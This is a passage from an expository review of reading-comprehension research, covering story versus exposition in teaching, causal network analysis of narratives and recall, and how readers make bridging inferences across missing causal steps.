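The readers' task may matter more. Soares and colleagues noticed that students tended to do better with exposition when they read to study or when the task was about their own performance. In the discovery-story experiment, students read the texts to judge their quality. A student who expects a test may look for facts to memorise and find that the plot gets in the way.

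### Plots that carry the explanation

Wolfe and Mienko suggest that a story will teach more when the facts are integral to its events. A reader can test this by removing the explanation and seeing whether the plot still works. Dana's plot depends on the valve, but a writer could cut most of the anatomy from Alex's story and keep the plot.

Browning and Hohenstein's experiment is a good example of an integral plot. The texts explained evolution, which is a sequence of events, and the children who read the exposition got the order wrong more often than those who read the narrative. The narrative had an advantage because it followed the order of the process. A process account might have done just as well here. The experiment compared the narrative with an exposition that left children confused about time, so it can't show that they needed a character.

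McQuiggan and colleagues (2008) taught eighth-graders science through either an exposition or a mystery-solving game with a full or minimal plot. The exposition produced the largest gains. In Soares and colleagues' figures, the minimal story was 0.62 behind the exposition and the full story was 0.99 behind. Some of that gap may come from the demands of playing a game, which the exposition didn't have. Those demands are less of a problem when comparing the two games, where the full story was 0.32 behind the minimal one. McQuiggan and colleagues thought that the storyline may have overloaded the students, who took the test on the same day.

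Educational games are the extreme case of adding a plot to a lesson. Critics argue that players become engaged with the adventure rather than the subject. Finding out which of several suspects is lying, for example, doesn't teach a player any biology. But if players can solve the mystery only by working out how an infection spreads, their interest in the outcome gives them a reason to learn the science.

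Some findings don't fit this distinction. Hong and Lin-Siegler compared stories about scientists' struggles with stories about their achievements, and only the struggle stories helped. They may have helped because a failed attempt shows the reader the reason for the next step. That wouldn't account for a later study, in which Lin-Siegler and colleagues (2016) gave 402 high-school students stories about scientists' intellectual struggles, personal struggles, or achievements. Both kinds of struggle story led to better results than the achievement story, even though a scientist's personal hardships don't help explain the science. The effects were tiny (0.09 or less, as calculated by Soares and colleagues), but they suggest that a story can also motivate students by persuading them that people like them can do science.

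A story whose plot is built around a causal explanation can teach a false explanation as well as a true one. Legare and colleagues (2013) told children aged 5 to 12 one of three versions of evolution, in which animals changed because they wanted to, because they needed to, or through natural selection. The children then tended to explain evolution in the terms of the version they had heard. A story in which a giraffe wants a longer neck is easy to follow and its plot is integral to its explanation, but the explanation is false.

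In the cistern example, Dana's wish to sleep is therefore harmless, because it explains only why Dana acts. Saying that the float "wants" to reach the top of the tank would be worse, because it would give readers a reason for the float's movement that has nothing to do with water lifting it. They would then have trouble predicting what happens when the float cracks.

### Whether readers notice what they have learned

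These experiments mostly measure what people learned, not what they thought they had learned. Students generally overestimate how well they have understood a text. To find out whether stories make this worse, researchers have to compare each reader's confidence with their score. If story readers expect to score 80% and exposition readers expect 65%, but both score 60%, the story has made readers more confident without improving their understanding.

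*How text genre and question type shape comprehension calibration* reports an experiment that put the same facts into a story and an exposition. The 407 primary and secondary school students answered comprehension questions and then rated their confidence. The study's rationale is that researchers know little about how genre affects the accuracy of these ratings.

There is some reason to expect stories to mislead readers about how much they have learned. Wolfe and Woodwyk found that people who read a story remembered more of their text than people who read an exposition, but less of the content the two texts shared. If people judge their learning by how much they remember, the story readers would have felt better informed while knowing less about the subject. This could happen even if they remembered the text accurately, because the extra material they remembered was specific to the story.

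Stories don't always feel easier than expositions. Romero and colleagues asked the fourth-graders who read about gorillas and seabirds which of their two books was easier to understand, which was easier to remember and which they liked more. Many had no preference, and the choices children did make were 49% for the story and 51% for the exposition. They had just retold the stories considerably better than the expositions, but apparently hadn't noticed the difference.

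## Causal structure and what readers remember

The experiments described so far compare whole texts. In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Trabasso and colleagues compared the events within a single story. They mapped the causal connections between the events and found that readers were more likely to remember events with many connections. If causal connections make a story memorable, they should make a process account memorable too.

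### Drawing a causal network

A story of seven events is enough to show the method:

1. Ana wants a bicycle.
2. The bicycle costs 80.
3. She has 20.
4. She takes a job at a bakery.
5. The bakery has a blue door.
6. She earns 60.
7. She buys the bicycle.

The analyst first splits the text into events, which include states such as the price of the bicycle. In *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, Fletcher and Bloom (1988) started a new event at every sentence boundary, and at a clause boundary only if the two clauses had different causes or consequences. By this rule, their ten-sentence story about a farmer trying to get a donkey into a barn has 19 events.

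Next, the analyst applies the counterfactual test to each pair of events: would the later one have happened without the earlier one? Cevasco and Acosta Buralli (2023), in *Construction of coherence in the comprehension of narratives*, list two further conditions. The cause has to come before the consequence, and it must still be in force when the consequence happens. Ana's wish meets the second condition at the shop because she hasn't changed her mind. Seven events make 21 pairs, and seven of the pairs pass:

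- Ana would not have taken the job if she hadn't wanted the bicycle, if it had been much cheaper, or if she had already had the money (1–4, 2–4, 3–4).
- She would not have earned the 60 without the job (4–6).
- She would not have bought the bicycle without wanting it, and she needed both the 20 and the 60 to pay for it (1–7, 3–7, 6–7).

The analyst draws a line for each connection to form the causal network, then looks for the causal chain that runs from the opening to the outcome, which here is 1–4–6–7. The last step is to mark the dead ends, which contribute nothing to the outcome. The blue door has no connections, but an event with a cause can be a dead end too. For example, Ana might get flour on her shoes at the bakery, with no further consequences.

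| Event | Causes | Consequences | Connections | Place in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wants a bicycle | – | 4, 7 | 2 | On the chain |
| 2. It costs 80 | – | 4 | 1 | Leads into the chain |
| 3. She has 20 | – | 4, 7 | 2 | Leads into the chain |
| 4. Takes the job | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 4 | On the chain |
| 5. Blue door | – | – | 0 | Dead end |
| 6. Earns 60 | 4 | 7 | 2 | On the chain |
| 7. Buys the bicycle | 1, 3, 6 | – | 3 | On the chain |

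The theory predicts that readers will remember the job best and the blue door worst.

The counterfactual test identifies causes that are necessary but not always sufficient. Earning 60 made the purchase possible, but Ana could still have spent the money on something else. Van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues (2000) write in *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing* that a causal relation is strongest when the first event is both necessary for the second and likely to lead to it.

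Even in a story this small, some of the connections are debatable. *Predicting Without Modeling* (Frank, Koppen and colleagues, 2005) describes a version of the test that rules out a direct connection between two events if an event in between is a consequence of the first and a cause of the second. Strictly applied, this removes 1–7 and 3–7, because the job comes between them, and leaves the purchase with one connection instead of three. An analyst could reply that the wish also matters directly at the shop, since Ana wouldn't spend 80 on a bicycle she no longer wanted. The job ranks first and the door last under either rule, but the ranking of the other events depends on which rule is used.

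"She has 20" is awkward for another reason. It counts as a cause of the job if we imagine Ana had more money, and as a cause of the purchase if we imagine she had less.

### Recall

John Black and Gordon Bower reported in 1980 that readers recall events on the causal chain better than events off it. Trabasso and Paul van den Broek confirmed this in 1985 and found that readers also recall an event better when it has more connections. Fletcher and Bloom then looked for both effects in individual ideas, which are smaller than events. For example, the fact that the farmer's stone is large counts as one idea.

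Their 48 undergraduates each read eight short stories at normal speed. Afterwards, with only the titles as a cue, they wrote down as much as they could of the middle four. For each idea, Fletcher and Bloom calculated the share of students who recalled it and tested how well three measures predicted that share:

| Measure | Variance explained on its own | Variance it adds to the other two |
|---|---|---|
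| Whether the idea's event is on the causal chain | 24% | 5% |
| Number of causal connections of the idea's event | 22% | 2% |
| Number of other ideas about the same person or thing | 2% | 0% |

Together, the three measures explained 27% of the variance in recall between ideas. The two causal measures added little to each other because events on the causal chain usually have more connections. The third measure barely predicted recall by comparison. A story about a donkey mentions the donkey constantly, but this evidently does little to help readers remember any one idea about it.

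A reader can't compare every event with every other event, because short-term memory holds only a few ideas at a time. Fletcher and Bloom therefore modelled a reader who takes in one sentence per cycle and carries a few earlier ideas over to the next. The longer an idea stays in short-term memory, the better its chance of being remembered:

chance of recall = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the chance of recalling an idea that was in short-term memory for one cycle, and k is the number of cycles. If p is 0.3, an idea that stays for three cycles has a 0.66 chance of recall. The carried-over ideas also determine which causal connections the reader can notice without searching long-term memory. Fletcher and Bloom compared several strategies for choosing them:

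| What the reader carries over | Connections the reader can notice | Variance in recall explained |
|---|---|---|
| A topic idea and a recent idea related to it | 43% | 21% |
| The latest event on the causal chain | 61% | 31% |
| The latest event on the chain and the current goal | 70% | 27% |

With the second strategy, someone reading about Ana keeps the job in mind while reading about the blue door, and can use it to explain the 60. But by the time Ana buys the bicycle, this reader is no longer thinking about her wish for one. Fletcher and Bloom were surprised that adding the goal made the predictions worse. They suggest that keeping the goal in mind as well would overload short-term memory, and that readers may bring it back when they can't connect a new sentence to the previous event.

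The 31% therefore comes from a model of both memory and causal structure. Causal structure alone explained 27% of the variance, so adding memory improved the result only slightly, though the improvement is statistically significant. A model that carried over randomly chosen ideas still explained 18%, because more than a quarter of the causal connections lie within a single sentence, where any reader can notice them. Causal structure is clearly related to recall in these stories, but more than two thirds of the variance has some other source.

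### Importance and speed of retrieval

Readers also consider events with more causal connections more important. Trabasso and Linda Sperry found this in 1985 when college students rated the events of stories. O'Brien and Myers (1987), in *The role of causal connections in the retrieval of text*, tested it with 16 passages of a different kind. In one, Cathy goes Christmas shopping, buys her daughter a doll early on, and later stops at a bakery for a pie. For each passage, 40 people had judged which of two such items was more important. The difference in the number of causal connections explained 37% of the variance in these judgements. Six measures unrelated to causal structure, including word length and reading time, together explained 14%.

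O'Brien and Myers were mainly interested in how quickly people can retrieve information from a text they have just read. Forty undergraduates read passages and answered questions aloud, such as what Cathy bought at the bakery. They took about 1.9 seconds on average, whether the item had appeared early or late in the passage, and were no slower after long passages than after short ones.

Distance in the causal network did matter, especially the number of connections on the shortest path from the first event. In Ana's story, the first event is her wish. The job is one connection away from it, and the earnings are two. The purchase comes last in the text, but it is only one connection away because the wish connects to it directly. Students should therefore retrieve the purchase faster than the earnings.

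Five causal measures together explained 80% of the variance in the differences between early and late items. Six other measures explained 22%, which is no better than chance. The results were similar in a second experiment, in which students counted backwards before each question to clear their short-term memory.

The 80% comes from only 16 passages, and five meaningless measures would on average explain a third of the variance among 16 results. A standard correction for this lowers the 80% to about 70%. The second experiment used new students but the same passages, so it doesn't show that the result extends to other texts. O'Brien and Myers predicted the difference between two selected items in each passage, while Fletcher and Bloom predicted recall of every idea in their stories, so the gap between the 80% for speed and the 27% for recall doesn't show that causal structure matters more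 for speed.

In this study's two experiments, the length of the path predicted retrieval time, but the number of connections was not a significant predictor once path length was included. The results therefore do not quite support the claim for which van den Broek and colleagues later cited the study, that readers retrieve statements with more connections more quickly. The number of connections did matter in an earlier experiment that O'Brien and Myers reanalysed, in which people came across a reference to the doll or the pie while still reading. O'Brien and Myers suggest that someone in the middle of a passage has several events in mind and can reach an item from any of them, whereas someone who has finished has to start from the beginning.

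### A network or a chain

Early theories described a reader's memory of a story as a linear chain of events, each connected to its neighbours. Cevasco and Acosta Buralli point out that the chain model allowed each statement only one causal connection and gave no explicit criteria for identifying it. In the network model, one event can have several causes, as Ana's job has three, and events far apart in the text can be connected. The model can also represent causes that act side by side, such as the parallel paths researchers describe in language models.

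Van den Broek and Lorch (1993), in *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts*, tested which of the two better describes what readers have in memory. In three experiments, people read short stories and then had to recognise events from them as quickly as possible. Just before each target event, they read another sentence, called a prime. Some primes reminded them only of the story in general. Others described a specific event that was either causally related to the target or not, and either next to it in the text or further away.

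Suppose the prime is "Ana wants a bicycle" and the target is "She buys the bicycle". In a linear chain, the wish is far from the purchase, so reading about it should give readers no special advantage in recognising the target. In a network, the two are directly connected, so thinking of one should make the other easier to recognise.

The results supported the network. People recognised an event faster after a causally related prime than after an unrelated or general one, even when the two events were not adjacent in the text. This also casts some doubt on the idea that readers keep only the latest event of the chain in mind, since such readers would miss many distant connections. Perhaps readers do return to earlier goals, as Fletcher and Bloom suspected.

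### Films and spoken recall

Most of these stories are a few sentences long, and psychologists wrote or adapted them for the purpose. Lee and Chen (2022), in *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events*, used films instead. Fifteen people watched ten short films in a brain scanner and then retold the plots aloud without prompts. Coders marked the pairs of events they considered causally related. The study weighted each connection by the share of coders who marked it, then added up the weights of an event's connections to get its causal centrality.

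People were more likely to recall events with higher causal centrality. The correlation was 0.29 across 204 events, which corresponds to about 8% of the variance. Lee and Chen also found that recall was 10 to 17 percentage points higher (95% interval) for the most central 40% of events in each film than for the least central 40%. Events at the beginning or end of a film had no detectable advantage, although people usually remember the first and last items of a random word list best.

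Events can also resemble each other without being causally connected, for instance when two scenes involve the same people and the same car. Lee and Chen measured this semantic similarity with software that converts descriptions of events into numbers. An event's similarity to other events also predicted recall, with a correlation of 0.20. Causal connections still predicted recall after Lee and Chen controlled for semantic similarity, and similarity still predicted recall after they controlled for causal connections, so repeated subject matter does not fully explain the link between causal connections and recall.

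Lee and Chen then ran a preregistered online experiment. Each of 393 people watched one of ten new films and wrote down what they remembered. Causal centrality and similarity again predicted recall independently, and the estimated effect of centrality was more than twice as large. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the sample was large and the films were new.

*Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory* applied the method to branching stories, with a separate causal network for each path. Semantic and causal centrality both predicted which events people recalled. For one of the two stories, though, each path's causal network came from a single rater.

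The 8% for films is much lower than the 22% that Fletcher and Bloom found for the number of connections. Fletcher and Bloom's stories consist mostly of goals, attempts and outcomes, while a film also has faces, music and jokes, which people may remember for reasons other than their causal connections. Disagreement between coders may also have lowered the film figure. When Lee and Chen calculated causal centrality separately from each coder's ratings, the average correlation between coders was only 0.34. Averaging over coders removes some of this noise, but probably not all.

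### Changing the connections

Most of this evidence is correlational. Researchers measure the connections a story already has, and a well-connected event often stands out in other ways. For example, taking the job is the only thing Ana does to solve her problem, and readers might remember it for that reason alone. A stronger test is to change an event's connections and see whether memory changes.

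Van den Broek and Trabasso (1986), in *Causal networks versus goal hierarchies in summarizing text*, wrote versions of a story in which the same goal was a main goal in one version and a subgoal in another. Cevasco and Acosta Buralli report that making it a subgoal led readers to leave it out of their summaries more often only if it also lost causal connections. A goal's importance in a summary thus seems to depend more on its causal connections than on whether it is a main goal or a subgoal.

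Wolfe, Magliano and Larsen (2005), in *Causal and Semantic Relatedness in Discourse Understanding and Representation*, tested memory more directly. Their 52 students read 32 pairs of sentences. One pair ended with a man named Malcolm being carried to hospital unconscious. In the first sentence, a stray baseball hit him on the head, he had a great seat at the game, he collapsed while treating patients, or he was a family doctor. The baseball and the collapse are good explanations of the trip to hospital, while the seat and the profession are poor ones. The two medical sentences are also closer to the hospital in topic. Later, the students saw the first sentence and had to recall the second:

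| Students who recalled the second sentence | Similar topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|
| Strong causal connection | 81% | 80% |
| Weak causal connection | 80% | 59% |

On average, a strong causal connection raised recall from 70% to 81%. Because the sentence to be recalled was the same in every condition, its content can't explain the difference. But nearly all of the benefit came from sentence pairs with different topics. When the topics were similar, the causal connection added one percentage point.

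One explanation is that readers need only one good link between two sentences, either a cause or a shared topic. If so, causal connections might add less to recall in expository texts, which usually stay on one subject. An explanation of a cistern is about floats and valves throughout, while a story may move from a bakery to a bicycle shop. However, recall in the other three conditions was around 80%, which may have been as high as it could go in this experiment. The test also measured whether students could recall a sentence, not whether they could use it to work out anything new.

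Wolfe and colleagues found a weaker effect in more natural texts. Thirty students read four short histories, including one about Paul Revere, and later wrote down what they remembered. Students were more likely to recall two sentences together if the sentences were causally related, but the effect fell just short of significance when the analysis treated the students as the sample (p = 0.07).

### A story about a mole

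One study of recall found no overall effect of causal connections, with a story much like Ana's. For Pavias, van den Broek and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Social-Cognitive Processing Demands and Structural Importance on Narrative Recall*, 92 children, adolescents and young adults read about Lommie, a mole who wants a shovel, can't afford one, works in a supermarket and buys it. Pavias and colleagues compared parts of the story that had four or more causal connections with parts that had three or fewer:

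| Share recalled | Ages 8–10 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 19–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer connections | 47% | 41% | 52% |
| Four or more connections | 35% | 48% | 59% |

The difference was not significant in any age group, though the pattern changed significantly between childhood and adolescence. If anything, the children recalled the well-connected parts less often. This conflicts with earlier studies cited by Pavias and colleagues, in which even four-year-olds recalled well-connected events better. Cevasco and Acosta Buralli cite the mole experiment alongside studies in which better-connected events seemed more important to readers, but the experiment's results don't support that finding.

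These results aren't strong evidence against the theory either. The analysis included only 19 parts of one story, and just six of those had three or fewer connections. Pavias and colleagues rightly allowed for some parts being easier to remember than others for unrelated reasons, but with so few parts, doing so can hide a real difference. Dividing the parts into two groups also discards information, since a part with no connections counts the same as a part with three.

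The experiment shows how a story's content can affect recall in ways that a count of causal connections doesn't capture. Children and adolescents were worse at recalling the parts about feelings and social interaction, such as Lommie hiding his tears from his mother. A causal network doesn't distinguish a connection that depends on understanding a character's feelings from one that depends on having enough money.

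### The analyst's judgement

The analyst who decides which events are connected has already understood the story, so a causal network is partly a record of how one careful reader interprets it. This makes it less surprising that the network predicts what other readers find important. The counterfactual test reduces this problem by giving analysts a common rule, but it doesn't remove it.

Chance can inflate the reported agreement between analysts. Van den Broek and colleagues asked 30 undergraduates to continue a story at 16 points, and 86% of the resulting sentences had a causal connection to the sentence before. Two judges agreed 91% of the time on whether a sentence had this connection. But two people who answered yes at random 86% of the time would agree on about 76% of the sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' score is about 0.63, which is respectable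 but leaves some of the judgments open to dispute.

Computer models haven't replaced the analyst. Trabasso and Jake Bartolone used one to predict how people would complete a sentence beginning "If only" after reading about a man who died in a car accident. The model starts from an analyst's network and adjusts the strength of each connection as it processes the text. Its final strengths explained 82% of the variance in people's answers. Frank and colleagues calculated that the starting strengths, taken directly from the analyst's network, explained 81%, so running the model added little to the prediction.

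### Causal networks without characters

The counterfactual test works just as well on expository text. In the process account of the cistern, nearly every event has a cause and a consequence, and there are no dead ends.

Dana's story adds a goal, which is to sleep. Goals tend to have many causal connections, because a character's goal causes everything they do to achieve it. Dana's goal is connected to lifting the lid and freeing the arm, but not to anything the valve does when the cistern is working. If well-connected events are easier to remember, adding a character will mostly help readers remember what the character did. This fits the finding that story readers recalled more of their text overall but no more of the science.

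Writers can also add causal connections to an exposition without adding a character. Cevasco and Acosta Buralli describe a biology passage about how insects and flowering plants influenced each other's evolution. A revised version adds that this influence allowed flowering plants to dominate the world so quickly and that their numbers rose as a result. According to the review, such revisions help high school and college students recall texts and answer questions about them. The additions also give readers more information, so the causal connections may not account for all of the improvement.

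A text's genre is therefore a poor guide to its causal structure. However, most of the evidence on causal networks comes from stories, and Fletcher and Bloom did not settle which ideas people keep in short-term memory when they read other kinds of text.

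## How readers handle missing causal steps

In a story, Ana takes a job at a bakery and later has earned 60. Readers infer, without noticing, that the bakery paid her, though the story never mentions it. Psychologists call this a bridging inference, a step that the text leaves out and the reader supplies to connect two statements. Nearly every text depends on such steps, and a text that stated them all would be unreadable. Comprehension suffers when readers can't supply a missing step or when they supply the wrong one.

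The psychologist Murray Singer and colleagues think of a bridging inference as a syllogism with a missing premise, as Kuperberg, Paczynski and Ditman explain in *Establishing Causal Coherence across Sentences*. In the example of Katie's bonfire, the missing premise is that water extinguishes fire. People answer a question about this premise faster after reading such a pair of sentences than after reading an unrelated pair, which suggests that the related sentences have already brought the premise to mind.

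According to the causal inference maker model, which Cevasco and Acosta Buralli describe, readers first check whether the previous event explains the current one. If it doesn't, they look for the missing cause in an earlier event or in their general knowledge. Someone who reads that Ana bought a bicycle might recall from earlier in the text that she wanted one, and infer from general knowledge that she paid for it.

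### Reading time and recall at different causal distances

Readers make most bridging inferences too quickly to describe them, so researchers look for evidence of them in reading times. They keep one sentence the same and change the sentence before it. If people then take longer to read the unchanged sentence, the extra time must be related to the connection between the two sentences.

Keenan, Baillet and Brown (1984) used this method in *The effects of causal cohesion on comprehension and memory*. In one set of materials, the second sentence is "The next day his body was covered in bruises." Kuperberg and colleagues illustrate the results with three possible first sentences:

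| First sentence | Time to read about the bruises | Later recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Joey's brother punched him again and again." | Shortest | Lower |
| "Joey's brother became furiously angry with him." | In between | Highest |
| "Joey went to a neighbor's house to play." | Longest | Lower |

If the brother punched Joey, the reader only needs to know that punches cause bruises to understand why Joey is bruised. If the brother was merely furious, the reader has to infer that he hit Joey. A visit to a neighbour could have led to bruises in many ways, and the reader has little reason to choose one.

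In the recall test, participants saw one sentence of a pair and tried to remember the other, with pairs at four degrees of causal distance. *Connectives and Causal Relatedness in Expository Text* (Simpkins, 2005) reports that recall improved over the first three steps from distant to close, then fell at the closest step to about what it was at the second, even though the closest pairs were the easiest to read.

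In *Degree of causal relatedness and memory*, Myers, Shinjo and Duffy (1987) had people rate how closely the sentences in each of a set of pairs were related, and used the ratings to predict reading time and recall. In one pair, a mirror falls and shatters after Dick either kicks the living-room wall or comes home late from an evening class. Reading time fell steadily as the sentences became more closely related, while recall was highest for moderately related pairs. *How the Brain Processes Causal Inferences in Text* describes this combination as a common result, and Golding and colleagues replicated both findings in 1995.

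Myers and colleagues attribute the peak to the inferences readers make. A reader who infers that the furious brother must have hit Joey forms an extra link between the two sentences, which later helps one sentence cue recall of the other. Readers have nothing to infer when the text says that the brother punched Joey, and they mostly don't try to infer a link when Joey visits a neighbour instead.

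Two other experiments support this explanation. Duffy, Shinjo and Myers (1990) asked one group to elaborate on the link between the sentences and another to study the sentences for a test. The group that elaborated forgot much less over the next two days. In a 1995 experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, a causal connection between two clauses that already shared a concept improved memory only when participants had to explain how the clauses were related, not when they read normally.

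In the experiment about Malcolm's trip to hospital, strong causal connections led to better recall than weak ones. This doesn't rule out the peak, because Wolfe and colleagues compared only two levels of connection, with average ratings of 4.84 and 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 6, and so couldn't have detected a peak between them.

### What slower reading shows

In Malcolm's experiment, students read at 384 milliseconds per syllable when the causal connection was strong and 479 when it was weak, so a ten-syllable sentence took nearly a second longer.

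A delay doesn't prove that readers found the missing step. Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge that readers might slow down only because they notice that two sentences don't fit together. Their follow-up experiments provide a little more evidence. When the causal connection was weak, students read the second sentence more slowly if it was about the same person as the first (468 milliseconds per syllable) than if it was about someone else (410). When the connection was strong, they read it faster if it was about the same person (378 against 422).

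This pattern makes sense if readers try to connect two events only when they have reason to expect a connection. If Malcolm has a good seat at a baseball game and Jim goes to hospital, the reader can treat these as two separate stories. However, the differences were statistically significant only when the analysis treated the sentences, rather than the students, as the sample.

Most of these experiments also show one sentence at a time, so readers can't go back. Nahatame (2022), in *Causal and Semantic Relations in L2 Text Processing*, let 45 Japanese students look back as they read pairs of English sentences, many based on those of Wolfe and colleagues, and tracked their eye movements. The fitted models imply that a typical reader spent about 17% longer reading the second sentence for the first time when the causal connection was weak. The chance of looking back at the first sentence rose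 from about 21% to 44%. Looking back is better evidence of an attempted repair than a long pause, though it doesn't show that the repair succeeded.

How similar the two sentences were in topic had no detectable effect on whether people looked back. But in an experiment by Todaro and colleagues (2010), cited by Nahatame, less skilled readers relied more on similarity of topic when judging whether two sentences fitted together, while skilled readers relied more on the causal connection. An explanation that stays on one topic may therefore seem coherent to a less skilled reader even when a step is missing.

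Kuperberg and colleagues measured the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word is harder to fit into its context. Their participants read three-sentence scenarios, one of which ended with Jill having sunburn on Monday. In the closely related version, Jill has fair skin and no sunscreen. In the moderately related version, the reader has to infer that Jill forgot to put sunscreen on.

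Words in unrelated scenarios produced the largest N400, and words in moderately related ones generally produced an intermediate one. The associations between words were equally strong in all three versions, which the older materials did not control for, so the difference seems to come from the situation described. Readers evidently use causal knowledge within half a second. However, the participants had to judge how related the sentences were, which may have led them to look for connections more than they normally would.

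### The search for explanations

The best-known theory of when readers make such inferences is the constructionist theory, which Graesser, Singer and Trabasso set out in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (1994). It holds that readers search for meaning. It assumes that in this search they pursue their own goals in reading, try to make the text coherent both from one sentence to the next and as a whole, and try to explain why the text mentions the actions, events and states that it does.

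If the third assumption is right, readers should routinely infer the causes of events and the goals behind actions, because these answer the question "why?" They should be much less likely to infer consequences that the text hasn't reached. For example, readers of Dana's story should wonder why the water is still running before they wonder about the water bill. Readers expect an actress who falls from the 14th floor to die, but they think of that outcome less readily if she falls from the first floor.

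In 1992, Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff proposed a rival theory that readers automatically make only the inferences they need to connect neighbouring statements, or those that rest on easily available knowledge. Under both theories, readers would infer the missing premise about Katie's bonfire, since it is necessary and familiar. The theories differ more over causes that readers would have to search for.

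The constructionist theory also allows for readers to give up when a text seems incoherent, when they lack the knowledge to explain it, or when their purpose doesn't require a situation model. These exceptions are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test, because any failure to find an inference can be attributed to one of them. They also apply to many people who read an explanation of an unfamiliar mechanism.

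### Unfamiliar exposition

Noordman, Vonk and Kempff (1992) studied readers faced with missing causal steps in *Causal inferences during the reading of expository texts*. In one of their examples, spray cans contain certain chlorine compounds as propellants because these compounds don't react with other substances. This explanation makes sense only if a propellant must not react with the product in the can. Most people don't know this beforehand, but they could work it out.

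Noordman and colleagues found that readers of unfamiliar texts rarely inferred a missing causal step while reading, even though the word "because" signaled a causal connection. They did infer it while reading if it was relevant to the information they were looking for. Otherwise, they worked it out only if a later question required it. In other experiments, Noordman and Vonk used texts about economics and found that the inferences readers made depended on whether they were economists.

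A later article by Cozijn, Noordman and Vonk distinguishes two processes that may explain this. A reader can register that one clause gives the cause of the other, and can also derive the general rule behind the connection and check it against what they know. The word "because" is enough for the first process. Someone who stops there will correctly report that chlorine compounds are good propellants because they don't react, without knowing why a propellant shouldn't react.

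Singer, Harkness and Stewart (1997) replied in *Constructing inferences in expository text comprehension* that the texts in the earlier study may have been too hard. Reading times in that study were long and highly variable, which can hide a real effect. With easier texts on unfamiliar subjects, Singer and colleagues found that readers did make causal inferences as they read.

In a further experiment, Singer and O'Connell (2003) compared texts that stated the missing premise with texts that left it out. People read more slowly when the premise was missing and "because" was present, but they later answered questions about the premise roughly as quickly as people who had read it. Together, the slower reading and quick answers are fairly convincing evidence that readers inferred the premise while reading.

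The two sides disagree less than it seems. Readers can infer a missing causal step in an unfamiliar text if the wording is easy and the premise they need is readily available. Otherwise, they often don't try. Neither result supports the assumption that readers will always fill in the missing step.

Simpkins's own experiment illustrates the difficult case. The 56 students read pairs of sentences based on encyclopedia articles about science and technology. One pair ended with scientists suggesting that Uranus must have rings. In the closest version, something around the planet had blocked the light of a star. In the most distant one, astronomers were merely tracking the planet's position. Half the students saw "therefore" between the sentences, which made no significant difference, so these figures average the two groups:

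| Causal relatedness | Reading time for the second sentence | Sentences recalled (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.2 seconds | 2.1 |
| Moderately low | 4.2 seconds | 2.1 |
| Moderately high | 4.0 seconds | 2.4 |
| High | 3.8 seconds | 2.5 |

The students read the most closely related sentences fastest, as in the experiments with stories. But recall didn't peak at the middle levels of relatedness, and the small differences in recall were not significant. Simpkins also tested whether the students had made the inference, by having them identify a related word, such as "cover", straight after reading. If they had already thought of something covering the star, they should have identified the word faster, but they were about equally fast at every level of relatedness.

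The results fit the idea that these readers noticed the gaps but didn't fill them. They could also be due to noise, and a second analysis, which grouped the sentences by their ratings, found no effect even on reading time. Simpkins suggests that the texts were too difficult and unfamiliar. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of the theory, but readers often meet explanations like these.

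Readers who fill a gap may fill it wrongly. Kraal, Koornneef and colleagues (2017), in *Processing of expository and narrative texts by low- and high-comprehending children*, asked 87 Dutch second-graders to say what they were thinking after each sentence of two stories and two expository texts. The children made more inferences overall when reading stories, but more invalid inferences from their own knowledge when reading expository texts. Children with poor comprehension were especially likely to make inaccurate inferences about expository texts.

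Some of the children with poor comprehension mostly repeated the text, while others added a good deal to it. Kraal and colleagues cite earlier research in which both types of struggling reader did equally badly on later tests. Readers can therefore fail to understand an explanation whether they add nothing to it or too much.

### Writing the missing steps into the text

Writers can state the missing steps to keep readers from leaving gaps open or filling them badly. Britton and Gülgöz (1991) did this in *Using Kintsch's computational model to improve instructional text*, with a text of about 1,000 words on the American air war over North Vietnam. They used Walter Kintsch's model of reading to find 40 places where a sentence didn't connect with what came before, and repaired each one. Students who read the repaired text remembered more of it, and their ideas of how its main concepts were related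 came closer to those of experts.

Kintsch's model identifies gaps where neighbouring statements share no concepts, so it isn't specifically a test for missing causes. Linderholm and colleagues (2000) focused on causes in *Effects of causal text revisions on more- and less-skilled readers' comprehension of easy and difficult texts*. They put events in chronological order, stated implicit goals and added missing explanations. The changes helped both skilled and less skilled readers with a difficult text but not with an easy one, presumably because readers could already bridge its gaps.

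Adding links between sentences seems to help readers less than supplying the missing information. *The Effect of Linguistic Cohesion on Prose Comprehension* reports an experiment in which 60 college students read one of two versions of a passage about gibbons. One version had about twice as many cohesive ties (pronouns, repeated words, conjunctions and other devices that link sentences). The two groups recalled the same number of detailed ideas. A writer who adds "therefore" to a sentence about valves prompts the reader to look for a connection without explaining it.

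Useful additions to a text help some readers more than others. McNamara and colleagues (1996), in *Are good texts always better?*, gave schoolchildren versions of a text about heart disease that differed in how explicitly they connected its ideas. Children who knew little about the subject learned more from the explicit version. Those who knew more did better with the less explicit version on tests of their situation model, which included problem-solving and inference questions, but not on tests of what the text stated.

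McNamara and colleagues argue that the gaps made knowledgeable readers work out connections they would otherwise have skimmed over. This resembles the explanation for why recall peaks at a middle causal distance. In both cases, readers benefit from supplying a step themselves, but only if they can.

A later experiment narrowed the finding. In *Reversing the reverse cohesion effect*, O'Reilly and McNamara (2007) gave undergraduates either a more explicit or a less explicit text about cell division. Among students who knew a lot about biology, less skilled readers did better with the less explicit text, but skilled readers did better with the more explicit one, perhaps because they read actively even when they don't have to. Leaving out steps on purpose is therefore a risky way to make readers think, especially if the writer doesn't know who the readers are.

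### Remembering a step that was never there

Readers who fill a gap in a text may later remember the missing step as something they read. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) showed this in *Scripts in memory for text* with stories about routine activities, such as a visit to the doctor. Psychologists call the usual sequence of actions in such an activity a script. When people recalled the stories, they included actions from the script that the text hadn't mentioned. For example, a story might go straight from a patient's arrival to seeing the doctor, and readers would remember a wait in between.

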